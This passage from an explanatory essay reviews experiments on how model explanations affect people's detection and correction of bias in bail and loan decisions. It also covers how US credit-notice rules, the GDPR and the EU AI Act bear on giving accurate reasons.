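Each row had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the first two rows differ greatly from the last two. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

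High agreement with the model's decisions did not keep the students from being misled. The group test of fairness preservation might not have helped either. If the third explanation disagreed with the model on 1.8 percent of each racial group, its demographic parity gap could differ from the model's by at most 3.6 points. The explanation could therefore nearly match the model's gap while hiding the model's use of race. The individual test would detect this whenever changing a defendant's race changed the model's decision, because the explanation's prediction would stay the same.

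Explanations can be arranged to make an unfair model look fair, so auditors should not rely only on those that its owner provides. When six students could ask for different explanations of a bail model, only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show how well this works, but the result suggests that auditors should be able to ask their own questions.

### Whether people correct the bias

Noticing that a model is unfair doesn't necessarily lead to fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues studied whether people noticed unfairness and how fair their decisions were, by asking 350 people to each predict whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw the model's prediction for every applicant, and about three fifths also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it.

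The researchers had made the model biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted repayment for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone who had seen gender or the university that the model favoured men. Some of those who had seen the university also learned which universities were associated with women. The table shows what changed. "More equal" means that participants' rate of predicted repayment for women moved closer to their rate for men.

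| What the researchers added | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | More people noticed; decisions less equal | No clear change in noticing; decisions less equal |
| Facts about the bias, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change |
| Facts about the bias and the universities, without explanations | Not tested | More people noticed; no clear change in decisions |
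| Facts about the bias, with explanations already present | No clear change in noticing or equality | People rated the model less fair; decisions more equal |
| Facts about the bias and the universities, with explanations already present | Not tested | More people noticed; decisions more equal |

The first row supports the worry about legitimacy. The charts were faithful because they came directly from the weights of a logistic regression. When gender appeared, the charts helped people see that the model was unfair to women, yet these people predicted repayment for fewer women than people who saw no chart did. Their predictions for men did not change significantly. When the university appeared instead of gender, people became less fair to women without noticing anything wrong.

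Participants' written comments suggest why. Some who saw the charts said that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college, and praised the coeducational colleges. Those who did not see the charts relied more on their own opinions of the universities. Even after learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

Explanations also raised accuracy in this experiment, but that is weak evidence in their favour. The researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid less often, and then estimated accuracy from those odds, so following the model's bias was bound to look more accurate.

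Learning about the bias partly reversed the effect of the charts. Among people who saw gender, those with charts predicted repayment for more women afterwards, although the ratio between women and men did not change significantly. A survey between the two rounds had also asked about fairness, which may have prompted some of the change. But people without charts answered the same survey, and their decisions did not become more equal.

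People given both charts and facts recognised unfairness better than people given neither, but their decisions were no fairer. In every condition, people working with the model made decisions that were fairer to women than the model's own. Showing people only the charts seems to have weakened a correction they were already making.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions. If that happens in banks, a loan officer could carry a model's bias over to applications that the model never scores.

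These findings don't make a false explanation preferable. Most of the law students who saw no mention of race or gender wanted to deploy the model, but almost nobody who read its rules trusted it. The true explanation is clearly better for an auditor deciding whether a bank may use a model. Loan officers who work with a biased model also need to know how it treats each group, but the experiments give little reason to rely on the officers to correct the bias. Removing the bias from the model would be safer where the bank can do so.

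None of the three experiments involved people who had been refused something. The experiments therefore can't show whether a rejected applicant would find a discriminatory reason useful or merely hurtful, or whether she would challenge the decision.

### Legal duties to give reasons

US law treats the accuracy of a lender's stated reasons and the fairness of its decision as separate matters. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the regulation's text and the legislation's purposes both require the principal reasons in a credit notice to reflect the real basis of the decision. The ban on considering gender in loan decisions applies regardless of what the notice says.

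Suppose group membership in the loan model represents gender, and the letter has room for two reasons. The largest negative contributions are −2 for income and −1.5 for group. A truthful letter would therefore reveal that the bank had broken the ban, while naming debt instead of group would misstate the principal reasons. The bank can obey both rules only by removing the group penalty, so a duty to give accurate reasons should discourage open discrimination even if few applicants complain.

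A faithful explanation would do less to reveal a smaller or hidden bias. If the penalty were 0.5 points, it would rank third among the reasons for this applicant, so a truthful letter with two reasons would not mention it. If the penalty applied to the district, the letter would list only the address. A regulator would need to test the model or compare outcomes between groups to find either problem.

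According to Dodge and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give affected people meaningful information about the logic behind automated outputs. The EU's AI Act also sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. A general account of how a bank weighs income, debt and address could count as information about the logic. But in the experiment on reoffending, explanations of individual cases better revealed when race had made a difference, so a refused applicant would probably learn more from an explanation of her own score.
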